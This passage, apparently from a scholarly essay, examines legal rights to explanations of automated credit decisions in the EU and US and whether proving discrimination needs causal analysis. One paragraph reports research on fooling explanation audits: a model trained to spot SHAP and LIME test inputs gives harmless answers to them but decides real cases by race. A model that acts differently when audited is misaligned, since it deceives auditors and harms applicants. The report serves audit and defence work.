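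The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to the court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe its procedure so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

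This last suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It concerns variation in the data and does not mention whether the customer could earn more or what else would change if she did, so an agency can follow it by rerunning its software on an edited file.

The wording of the judgment also favours marginal Shapley values over conditional ones. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the customer may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". In the lending market, conditional values attribute 40% of the applicant's score to her employment length, which the bank's software ignores. A bank that sent her those values would be describing a procedure it had not applied. Marginal values would correctly attribute the score to savings alone.

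### SCHUFA and the weight of each kind of data

Germany's best-known credit bureau, SCHUFA, estimates how likely people are to pay by comparing their data with those of statistical groups that had similar profiles in the past. For years, people with poor scores had nobody to complain to, because the bank pointed to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank decided. The EU court closed this gap in December 2023. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the score is decisive for what a lender then does.

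That left the customer to prove that the score had been decisive, although she couldn't see how the bank had decided. On 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice said that if a refusal follows soon after SCHUFA has sent a score, courts should presume that the score led to it. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule.

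The presumption uses a correlation in time to answer a causal question. That correlation is weak evidence, since the bank might have refused her anyway because she already owed it money. But the presumption makes sense as a rule about who must prove what, because the bank can check whether it would have lent to her with a better score and she cannot.

SCHUFA formally won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). The written reasons were less favourable to the company. According to Rijo's *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026), if a score really decided whether someone got a contract, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. The types include past payment defaults, recent credit activity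 and length of credit history.

SCHUFA's letters from 2023 already gave the claimants part of this by listing their stored data, the scores sent to other companies and a risk rating for each type of data. But a poor rating for recent credit activity means little to someone who doesn't know whether that type of data contributes 2% of the score or 40%. The missing information is a feature attribution for groups of inputs, which SCHUFA could calculate from its own formula.

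Hubrig, a critic of the ruling, objects that people cannot demand the weights until a score has harmed them. The judgment gives no such right to someone who wants to check the system before applying for a flat. The court also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

A new German law may have restored much of what Hubrig finds missing. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, in force since 20 November 2026, requires anyone who produces such a score to disclose, on request, the personal data and criteria used, the weights of the categories and of the most influential criteria, how much the score means, and who received it. The section's text appears in the Bundestag's committee report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The text does not require an earlier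 refusal.

Section 37a also restricts what a score may be based on. Scoring companies have to show, by a recognised statistical method, that the data they use are relevant to the probability they calculate. An input could meet this requirement by predicting repayment without having any effect on it, just as the size of a breakfast helps to diagnose diabetes without causing it.

### Two more European rights

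Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. It applies even if a bank employee makes the final decision, so it covers more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

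Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little in lending. It matters more in areas such as hiring, where a person usually makes the final choice and the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions may not apply.

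It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Commission's proposal delayed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems but did not change the date for Article 86. A bank could argue that Article 86, which covers only high-risk systems, has no effect until that definition applies. Until a court decides, a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR and the credit directive.

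### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender must give have little to do with causes in the applicant's life. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The lender must name a factor such as the age of her car even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. A notice based on conditional Shapley values could break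 this rule by naming employment length when the model scores only savings.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of picking the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. When a score is a simple sum of points, the first method gives exactly the marginal Shapley values, and the second gives marginal Shapley values with a different comparison group. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 55:

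| | Job length | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Average of those who just passed | 32 | 24 | 56 |

Compared with all applicants, she lost 10 points on job length and 13 on savings, so savings are the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she lost 12 and 9, and job length is the main reason. Both answers describe the model correctly and both would be lawful, but a lender that names only one reason can choose which one she hears. It could avoid the problem by naming both. (The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help anyone.)

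In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, told lenders that a model too complex to explain does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item is not the real reason. The bureau withdrew a large batch of its earlier guidance in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons does not depend on either statement because it comes from the statute and Regulation B.

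### What would satisfy these duties

The duties have different triggers and different wording, but they ask for similar things.

| Source of the duty | What the applicant must be able to learn | What this concerns |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which of her data the decision-maker used, and how | The model |
| German data protection act, section 37a | The data, the main weights and the meaning of the score | The model, and how well its score predicts payment |
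| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic, the risks and their effect on the decision | The model and the lender's procedure |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The model and the lender's procedure |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for the refusal | The model |

None of these provisions requires a causal graph of the applicant's life. The closest they come to a claim about the world is the meaning of a score, for example that 92% of people with this score pay their bills. This is a statistic about a group, which a bureau can check against its records.

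A marginal attribution or a tested counterfactual would supply most of what the legal texts require, though the two answer different questions. For example, the other bank from the section on recourse lends when E + S is at least 0. It refuses an applicant with employment of −0.2 and savings of +0.1, because her score is −0.1. The marginal attribution is −0.2 for employment and +0.1 for savings, so her savings counted in her favour. Yet savings of 0.2 would have got her the loan. Regulation B calls for the first kind of answer, and the EU court suggested the second. A bank that sent both would tell her more than either law clearly requires.

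Articles 18(8) and 86 require more than an attribution for the software, because they cover the whole procedure. If a loan officer saw the score and then refused an applicant, the attribution cannot show whether the officer would still have refused her if the score had been better. To find out, the bank has to ask the officer or look at what officers did in similar cases.

### Speaking up for oneself

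An institution could satisfy the law and still serve the applicant poorly. In 2022 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh made an influential case for a moral right to explanation, based on what she calls "informed self-advocacy", roughly a person's ability to represent her interests and values to an institution that has power over her, and to pursue them within its rules. Someone who doesn't know why a bank refused her can't plan for her next application or argue with the last decision. People cannot realistically avoid banks, employers and public offices, so these institutions owe them the information that self-advocacy requires.

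A refused loan applicant needs more than a list of inputs. To plan, she needs to know how the bank's rules will treat her after she changes something. This is recourse, and it requires causal knowledge. To contest the refusal, she needs to know which rule the bank applied and what is supposed to justify it. "We refuse people with savings below 0" states the rule, but whether the rule is good depends on how savings are related to repayment.

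Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, report that some philosophers accept the conclusion but doubt that self-advocacy alone can support it. They distinguish three purposes of explanation. Justification concerns whether the bank should be using this model, recourse concerns how to change a future decision, and contestability concerns how to overturn a past one. They define contestability as giving the person enough information to demand that the decision be revoked.

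The distinction affects who has to do the checking. Huang and Grote argue that the bank and its experts must show that the model is reliable and fair, and that ordinary applicants are entitled to assurance that somebody competent has checked. An applicant who contests a decision, however, has to find the error herself, so the quality of the information she gets matters much more for contesting a decision than for trusting the system in general.

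### Evidence that a refusal was wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) judge a bank by its own standards and distinguish two errors it can make. It may refuse someone who would have repaid, or its model may put her probability of repaying below the bank's threshold when people with her data repay often enough to be above it. Explanations of the model are poor evidence of either error.

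Suppose a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant that she would have got the loan after 25 months in her job instead of 24. If she is right to object that one month can hardly matter, the bank treats equivalent applicants differently, and one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake may be the approval at 25 months, in which case the bank was right to refuse her. Or suppose LIME's linear model indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If that is implausible and the linear model fits the bank's model well, the bank's model is inaccurate for some applications similar to hers, but not necessarily for hers.

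Freiesleben and colleagues prove results of this kind for three popular types of explanation, on the generous assumption that the applicant's intuition is correct, which it often won't be. A lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can be a bad sign if it comes from volatile self-employment. Even when the applicant is right, a bank could concede the point and stand by its refusal, since most models are wrong somewhere.

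They propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is a mistake in her data. Suppose the bank that adds E and S recorded her savings correctly as −1 but her employment as −1 when it is 1.2. With the right figure, her score would be 0.2 and the bank would have lent. The bank can hardly reply that its model is unreliable, because the same model produced the refusal. To make this argument, she must see the data and find out what the model would do with the correct values, so Freiesleben and colleagues want to let people test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

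A single counterfactual chosen by the bank might never lead her to the mistake. "You would have got the loan with savings of 1" is true in this example but doesn't mention employment. Huang and Grote likewise conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They add that the information a person needs is often too complex for a counterfactual, or outside what one can provide. They too propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

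Another kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. A bank makes arbitrary choices when it trains a model, such as the random starting point, and other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but give different predictions for some individuals. Suppose 70 of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct given her data, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong.

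The 30% applies to a model before anyone has seen its decision, so it is not the chance that her refusal is wrong. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal is either right or wrong, and if the 70 models are correct, it is right. The disagreement among the models shows that the outcome depended partly on chance in training, which is a good reason for a person at the bank to look at her file and a weaker reason to reverse the decision outright.

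The last kind is evidence that the model did not use. A professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at the student's earlier drafts, but software with a fixed list of inputs does not take them into account. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and they present a theorem that basing decisions on more information does not increase mistakes on average.

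The guarantee depends on how one counts mistakes. Suppose a bank requires a 90% probability of repayment and lends to 100 people with a probability of 91% each. About nine of them default. New evidence then divides the group into 50 people with a probability of 95% and 50 with 87%. The bank refuses the second 50, although about 43 or 44 of them would have repaid, and the expected number of mistakes rises from 9 to 46. A 90% threshold makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as a missed good loan, and in that case the expected cost falls from 81 to 66 times that of a missed good loan. More evidence therefore serves the bank's goals, but it may not reduce the number of people wrongly refused. The argument still holds for someone the bank has already refused, because if her evidence lifts her above the threshold, the bank has no reason of its own to keep refusing her.

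Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all this. On their reading, the right to express a point of view would cover new evidence, and "meaningful information" need not be limited to the explanation methods that researchers have developed. This reading is plausible for mistakes in data, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. It is less plausible for disagreement between models, because the EU court requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the bank did not apply the other 99 models.

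### Cost, secrecy and understanding

Huang and Grote cite philosophers who argue that these demands already go too far, because a right to explanation would hold algorithms to a standard that public offices, service companies and even good science do not meet. A loan officer who relied on experience never had to say how 99 equally experienced colleagues would have decided.

The cost depends on which information the bank provides. Rerunning a model on an edited file takes almost no time. Training 100 alternative models can be expensive, but the bank does it only once per version of its model and can use them for every applicant. Reading new evidence takes staff time in every case. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't afford to support challenges, it is questionable whether it should automate the decision. That seems reasonable for a mortgage but too strict for small decisions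 such as a €10 phone contract, where a quick human review might be enough.

Trade secrets are a weaker defence than they used to be. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's weights as a secret. In the 2026 judgments, the same court rejected the general claim that explaining how SCHUFA weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. The EU court had already ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at stake. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then balances the interests of both sides.

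Letting applicants question the model creates a different risk, which is that they could reconstruct it. If the bank's score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant, an applicant can reconstruct it exactly with 21 well-chosen questions. A bank can reduce this risk by answering only "loan" or "no loan" and limiting the number of questions, as both papers suggest. Someone checking a mistake in her own file needs only one or two questions, though many applicants could still pool their answers to reconstruct the score.

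The objection that people may not understand explanations is harder to dismiss for attributions than for counterfactuals. Huang and Grote cite an argument that interpreting most explanations takes statistical training and knowledge of the field, which the public lacks. They reply that counterfactuals are intuitive, since children learn, sometime between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about what might have happened. Yet the applicant in Günther and colleagues' example understood what balance the bank wanted, and went wrong by assuming that the rest of her file would not matter when she reapplied. A bank can prevent some mistakes like hers by stating that the explanation describes its decision on one file on one date.

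### Why her savings were low

Causes in the applicant's own life matter in law mainly through her right to give her point of view, where she is the one who explains them. The second applicant, for example, has a long employment history (E = +1) but low savings (S = −1). She might tell the bank that medical bills used up her savings and that she has since paid them all.

Whether this should change the decision depends on why people with low savings default more often. If low savings are only a sign of careless habits, she is probably a better risk than her score suggests, because the bills explain her low savings. If savings prevent default by covering a bad month, her risk is high regardless of why her savings are low. The bank's formula is the same in both cases, and so is every explanation of it that the law requires.

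If the bank had records of enough borrowers who had paid off large medical bills, it could check how often they default. Such borrowers are rare, so the employee who reviews the applicant's case will usually have to rely on a belief about why savings matter. Freiesleben and colleagues mention the intuition that only causally relevant inputs should affect a decision, but they leave how to use it in challenging decisions to future work. Knowing which belief the bank holds would help the applicant choose her evidence. She could show years of punctual payments if the bank worries about her habits, or insurance against losing her income if it worries about a bad month.

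## Does proving discrimination require a causal explanation?

The bank's model never receives the applicant's group, so group has a marginal attribution of zero for every applicant. Yet moving people from group −1 to group +1 would raise their average score by 0.8 standard deviations, and the bank approves about 33% of group −1 and 67% of group +1. Whether the bank has discriminated depends on the legal test. Some tests require a causal claim about the bank's reasons and others require one about its rule, but hardly any require an explanation of why the two groups have different savings.

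### Proxies

Savings are a proxy for group in this market, and someone could guess an applicant's group from savings alone with 67% accuracy. With ten such inputs, unrelated to one another within each group, accuracy would rise to 92%. Deleting group membership from the data therefore does little to stop a model with many inputs from treating the groups differently.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) analysed 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. None of the basic models received sensitive attributes, but a simple logistic regression approved applicants from a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. With a more accurate neural network, the ratio fell to 0.58. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, and the ratio in the lending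 market is about 0.5. Even among applicants who repaid, the regression's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

These figures don't prove that the bank did anything wrong. Almost every fact about a person carries some information about sex, age or ethnicity, and savings may be a good reason to lend. But a zero attribution for group doesn't prove the bank innocent either, because it would be zero whether the bank chose savings to predict repayment or to keep one group out.

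A dishonest lender could also fake a zero attribution for race. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, review research on making discriminatory models look fair. In one attack, Slack and colleagues (2020) trained a model to recognise the unrealistic files that SHAP and LIME use to test models. It gave harmless answers for those files but decided real cases by race. An auditor who reruns the model on real files, changing only the entry for race, has a better chance of catching this.

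### Was the attribute a reason?

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of an attribute such as race or sex, so alleging it means making a causal claim about the decision-maker. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court told courts to "change one thing at a time" and see whether the outcome changes. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but would have kept a woman attracted to men, has fired him because of his sex, even if sex was not the only cause.

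In *Comcast* the same year, the Court required people who allege racial discrimination in contracts to show that they would have got the contract but for their race. Employment law is less strict because it also forbids decisions in which race or sex was one "motivating factor", although an employer that would have made the same decision anyway owes less.

If a model receives the protected attribute as an input, an auditor can often apply the *Bostock* test without a causal graph by changing that input and rerunning the model. The software in the lending market has no such input to change, so it does not discriminate directly.

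The people who designed the rule may still have discriminated directly. If the bank chose savings because it knew the rule would exclude group −1, then group was a reason for the rule, and the bank discriminated directly by means of a proxy. The test is whether the bank would have chosen the same rule if the other group had had the lower savings. Emails and meeting minutes are better evidence of the bank's reasons than any attribution.

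### A test that nobody could explain

Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, concerns rules that treat everyone alike but put one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. According to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an American plaintiff in an employment case starts by identifying a neutral practice with a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well without the disparity.

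The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Essop* (2017) that claimants had to show that a test put their group at a disadvantage, but did not have to explain why. The Home Office required staff to pass a skills test before they could be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates over 35 at about 37% of the rate of younger ones, but nobody knew the reason. A lower court had ruled that the claimants must find it. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement, but the claimants still had to show that they had suffered the disadvantage themselves, so someone who failed because he turned up late could lose.

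In a case decided together with *Essop*, the reason for the pay gap was known and innocent. Prison chaplains' pay rose with length of service, and Muslim chaplains earned less on average because the prison service had employed only Christian chaplains on a salary until 2002. The court held that the pay scale still needed a justification, and accepted the prison service's because the service was already phasing the scale out. The lending market is similar in that the disadvantage also comes through length of employment.

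American courts have put more emphasis on causation. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a Dallas organisation sued over where Texas subsidised affordable housing. The state had approved tax credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but required "robust causality", meaning that a plaintiff who shows an imbalance must also point to a policy that causes it. The trial court later dismissed the claim because the organisation had not identified such a policy.

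Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about what the policy must cause. In 2018 one court allowed a challenge to a Virginia trailer park that required proof of legal residence, because the rule excluded far more Latino families than others. In 2019 another court rejected a challenge to Texas landlords who refused tenants with housing vouchers, most of whom were Black. The court reasoned that the landlords had not caused Black people to be the largest group of voucher holders.

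The bank would prefer the second approach, because it could truthfully say that it did not cause group −1 to have lower savings. Under the first approach, it is enough that the savings rule turns an existing difference into a difference in loans. If the bank chose borrowers by lottery instead, it would approve both groups at the same rate. This comparison changes only the bank's rule, so its result would be the same even if employment did not affect savings.

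The first approach seems better suited to the purpose of these laws. If a rule counted as the cause only when it had also created the underlying difference, hardly any neutral rule could be challenged. The employer or lender can still win by justifying the rule, and it knows more than the claimant about why the rule was adopted. But there must still be a link between the rule and the gap. If few members of group −1 apply for loans in the first place, a shortage of them among the bank's borrowers is not evidence against its savings rule.

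The last step of the American test, the search for an alternative, doesn't require a causal graph either. When Alcarva reweighted the training data to remove the association between group and outcome, the ratio of approval rates rose to 0.85, while the model's AUROC fell by only 1.1 points. A plaintiff could present such a model as a fairer alternative without knowing why the original produced a gap.

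### American rules in late 2026

Whether a plaintiff can use these arguments in the United States increasingly depends on the type of loan. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then removed it from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. According to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the bureau argues that the credit statute lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other laws.

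The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and an association of community developers sued to challenge the change on 29 October 2026, according to a release from their lawyers by Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

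Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act covers them. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to courts, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, but it cannot overturn *Inclusive Communities*. State laws still apply too, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Approval rates of 33% and 67% could therefore support a federal claim against a mortgage lender. Someone refused a credit card would probably have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the bureau has misread the statute.

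### *Mobley v. Workday*

In Derek Mobley's closely watched lawsuit against Workday over automated hiring, the court is still deciding who may sue together. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a disparate-impact claim (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have treated this as a sign of race.

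In June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in someone's employment history. Workday replied that its technology looks only at qualifications and not at protected traits, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This is the same defence as showing that an attribution method gives protected traits a score of zero. It may be true even if there is a large disparity. Workday had objected only that the plaintiffs added the proxy claim too late, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, so the ruling is not evidence that the software uses gaps as proxies.

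Causation became central in November. The court had provisionally allowed more than 15,000 people to join an age discrimination claim, and Workday asked it to reverse that decision. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments:

- There is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted or screened most of these people.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not contain it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
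- The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The first argument is strong where it is true, because software that never processed an application cannot have caused its rejection. The third is much weaker, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers turn them down, so they will mostly report rejections whether or not the software has any effect. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance at employers with and without the feature, or at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on. The judge will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

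Some states are barring a related defence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot answer a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool. The law covers a tool only if its output "meaningfully alters" the outcome, so the tool's effect on the decision still has to be shown.

### Counterfactual fairness

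Researchers have tried to define discrimination with causal models. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same for a person had she belonged to another group, with everything that depends on her group changing accordingly. For a person with inputs x in group a, and any other group a′, Kusner and colleagues (2017) require that

$$P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

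where Ŷ is the prediction and the arrow means that A is set by intervention.

The refused applicant belongs to group −1, so her employment of −1 implies a noise term of −0.5. If she belonged to group +1, the same noise term would give her employment of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and savings of −0.2. Her score would rise from −1 to −0.2, so the score is not counterfactually fair, but the bank would still have refused her. About half of the refused members of her group would have got a loan with the same increase of 0.8. Group membership causes the entire gap in approval rates, but it made no difference to the decision in her case.

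The bank could make the score counterfactually fair by adding 0.4 for members of group −1 and subtracting 0.4 for members of group +1. It would then approve 50% of each group. But it would have to ask applicants which group they belong to and use the answer. An applicant from group −1 with savings of −0.2 would get a loan, while an applicant from group +1 with savings of +0.2 would be refused. American credit law generally forbids using race or sex in this way, so a lender that removed the indirect effect could be accused of direct discrimination.

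### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A less demanding approach is to measure how a disparity arises before deciding what to do about it. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), divide it among causal mechanisms. The gap between two groups in an average outcome Y is the sum of three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{+,\,W_-} - Y_{-} \mid A = -1] \\
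\text{indirect} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{+} - Y_{+,\,W_-} \mid A = -1] \\
\text{spurious} &= \mathbb{E}[Y_{+} \mid A = +1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{+} \mid A = -1]
\end{aligned}$$

Here Y₊ and Y₋ are the outcomes if group were set to +1 or −1, and W stands for the variables through which group affects the outcome, such as employment and savings. In the term with W₋, a person's group changes but her employment and savings stay as they would be in group −1.

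The spurious part comes from common causes. For example, if the groups are religions, people in a poor region may be more likely both to be raised in one religion and to have low savings. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that changing someone's religion would not affect this part of the gap, because its source comes before religion in the causal order.

The table compares the bank with an invented second lender that has the same overall gap. The second lender marks members of group −1 down by 0.1 and members of group +1 up by 0.1, and part of its gap comes from region.

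| Part of the gap in average score | The bank | The second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.2 |
| Indirect, through employment and savings | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Spurious, through region | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An auditor who compared only the averages would find the two lenders equally suspect, although the second lender's formula includes a term for group. Rerunning the software can reveal only the direct part. The other two parts depend on a causal graph, which is difficult to learn. *Fair Enough?* adds that the more closely a measure is tailored to individuals, the less likely it is that observational data can determine it.

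### Who decides which paths are legitimate?

A causal graph cannot show whether a bank is allowed to judge people by their savings. Plečko and Bareinboim leave this to the legal doctrine of business necessity, which allows some inputs even though they are linked to a protected attribute. An analyst can then measure how much of the disparity passes through paths that business necessity does not justify.

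It is also uncertain which causal paths each legal doctrine covers. *Mind the Gap* (2024) interprets disparate treatment as a ban on direct effects and says disparate impact may cover all three kinds of effect. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) puts indirect effects under disparate treatment as well. Neither interpretation fits the law exactly. A bank that uses savings as a criterion in order to exclude group −1 commits disparate treatment through an indirect path. A bank that uses savings to predict repayment, without intending to exclude the group, has the same causal graph and the same effects.

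*Mind the Gap* also shows that excusing a path doesn't settle how large an effect it may have. Suppose 48% of one group and 52% of another repay their loans. A lender that can tell applicants apart only by group, and lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, will lend to everyone in the second group and no one in the first. A 4-point difference in repayment becomes a 100-point difference in lending. "Weak" business necessity allows the lender to reproduce the 4-point difference but not to amplify it, while "strong" necessity allows both.

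The choice of legitimate paths also determines which statistical measure of fairness a model will meet. In an experiment in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), treating no path as legitimate gave the smallest gap between groups but the largest departure from predictive parity, which roughly means that the same prediction carries the same risk in every group. Treating more paths as legitimate moved the model towards predictive parity. People who argue about which measure is correct are therefore often arguing about whether a lender or employer may rely on existing differences between groups.

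Legislatures and courts should settle that argument. In the chaplains' case, the path from religion through length of service to pay arose for innocent reasons, and the employer still had to justify it. A bank's data scientists can measure such a path, but the bank itself should not declare it legitimate.

### Can anyone change only a person's race or sex?

All of these definitions, and the *Bostock* test, require imagining a person with a different race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that a causal graph misrepresents what sex is. An arrow from sex to a career break, for example, implies that the break is a separate, later effect of sex, and that either could change without changing what the other means. But expectations about who looks after children are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. If so,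 the link is partly one of definition, and replacing a woman with a man who has the same career break changes more than one fact about the case.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* that social categories often cannot be manipulated in the way counterfactuals about them assume, and that results based on such counterfactuals can mislead. For example, to judge whether a Black applicant would have got a loan had she been white, one needs a theory of what race is and of which facts about her would stay the same.

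The majority in *Bostock* compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. Justice Alito, dissenting, compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but the majority's holds attraction to men fixed while Alito's holds sexual orientation fixed, and no experiment could show which is right.

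One reply from defenders of causal methods is that an experiment can change the race a decision-maker perceives without changing anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with typically Black names. Critics can answer that a name may also suggest social class, but the experiment is still good evidence of unequal treatment. This approach doesn't help with the bank, whose model does not take group membership as an input.

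Another reply, from Sen and Wasow (2016), is to treat race as a bundle of elements, such as neighbourhood, schooling and skin colour, and to study the elements that can change. In the lending market, one could ask what would happen if both groups had the same employment lengths. The gap in loans would disappear, and we can conclude this without imagining the applicant in another group.

These replies defend much of causal analysis, but not all of it. It was easy to calculate that the applicant would have had savings of −0.2 in group +1, because group is assigned by coin toss in the invented market. It is doubtful that such a number exists for a real person and a real ethnic group. Claims about indirect discrimination are less open to this doubt, because they concern what would happen if the bank changed its rule, which it can do at any time.

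### COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Race is not one of its inputs. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The journalists did not have the formula, so they fitted a regression to the scores. After adjusting for criminal history, later offences, age and sex, they reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score.

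A regression can attribute to race the effect of a poorly measured variable, so this result is weaker evidence that COMPAS penalised people for being Black than many readers thought. ProPublica sorted ages into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Suppose a score depends only on age and falls by half a point with each year of age among defendants under 25. If the Black defendants in that band are 20 on average and the white defendants are 22, their average scores will differ by one point, and a regression that includes only the age band will attribute that point to race.

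Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that something like this had happened. They partly reconstructed COMPAS and found that its scores fell steeply with age among younger defendants. After they subtracted an estimate of this curve, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They did not have the formula either, so they could not rule out that some other answer on the questionnaire acted as a proxy for race. They mainly objected that the formula's secrecy made such errors hard to notice.

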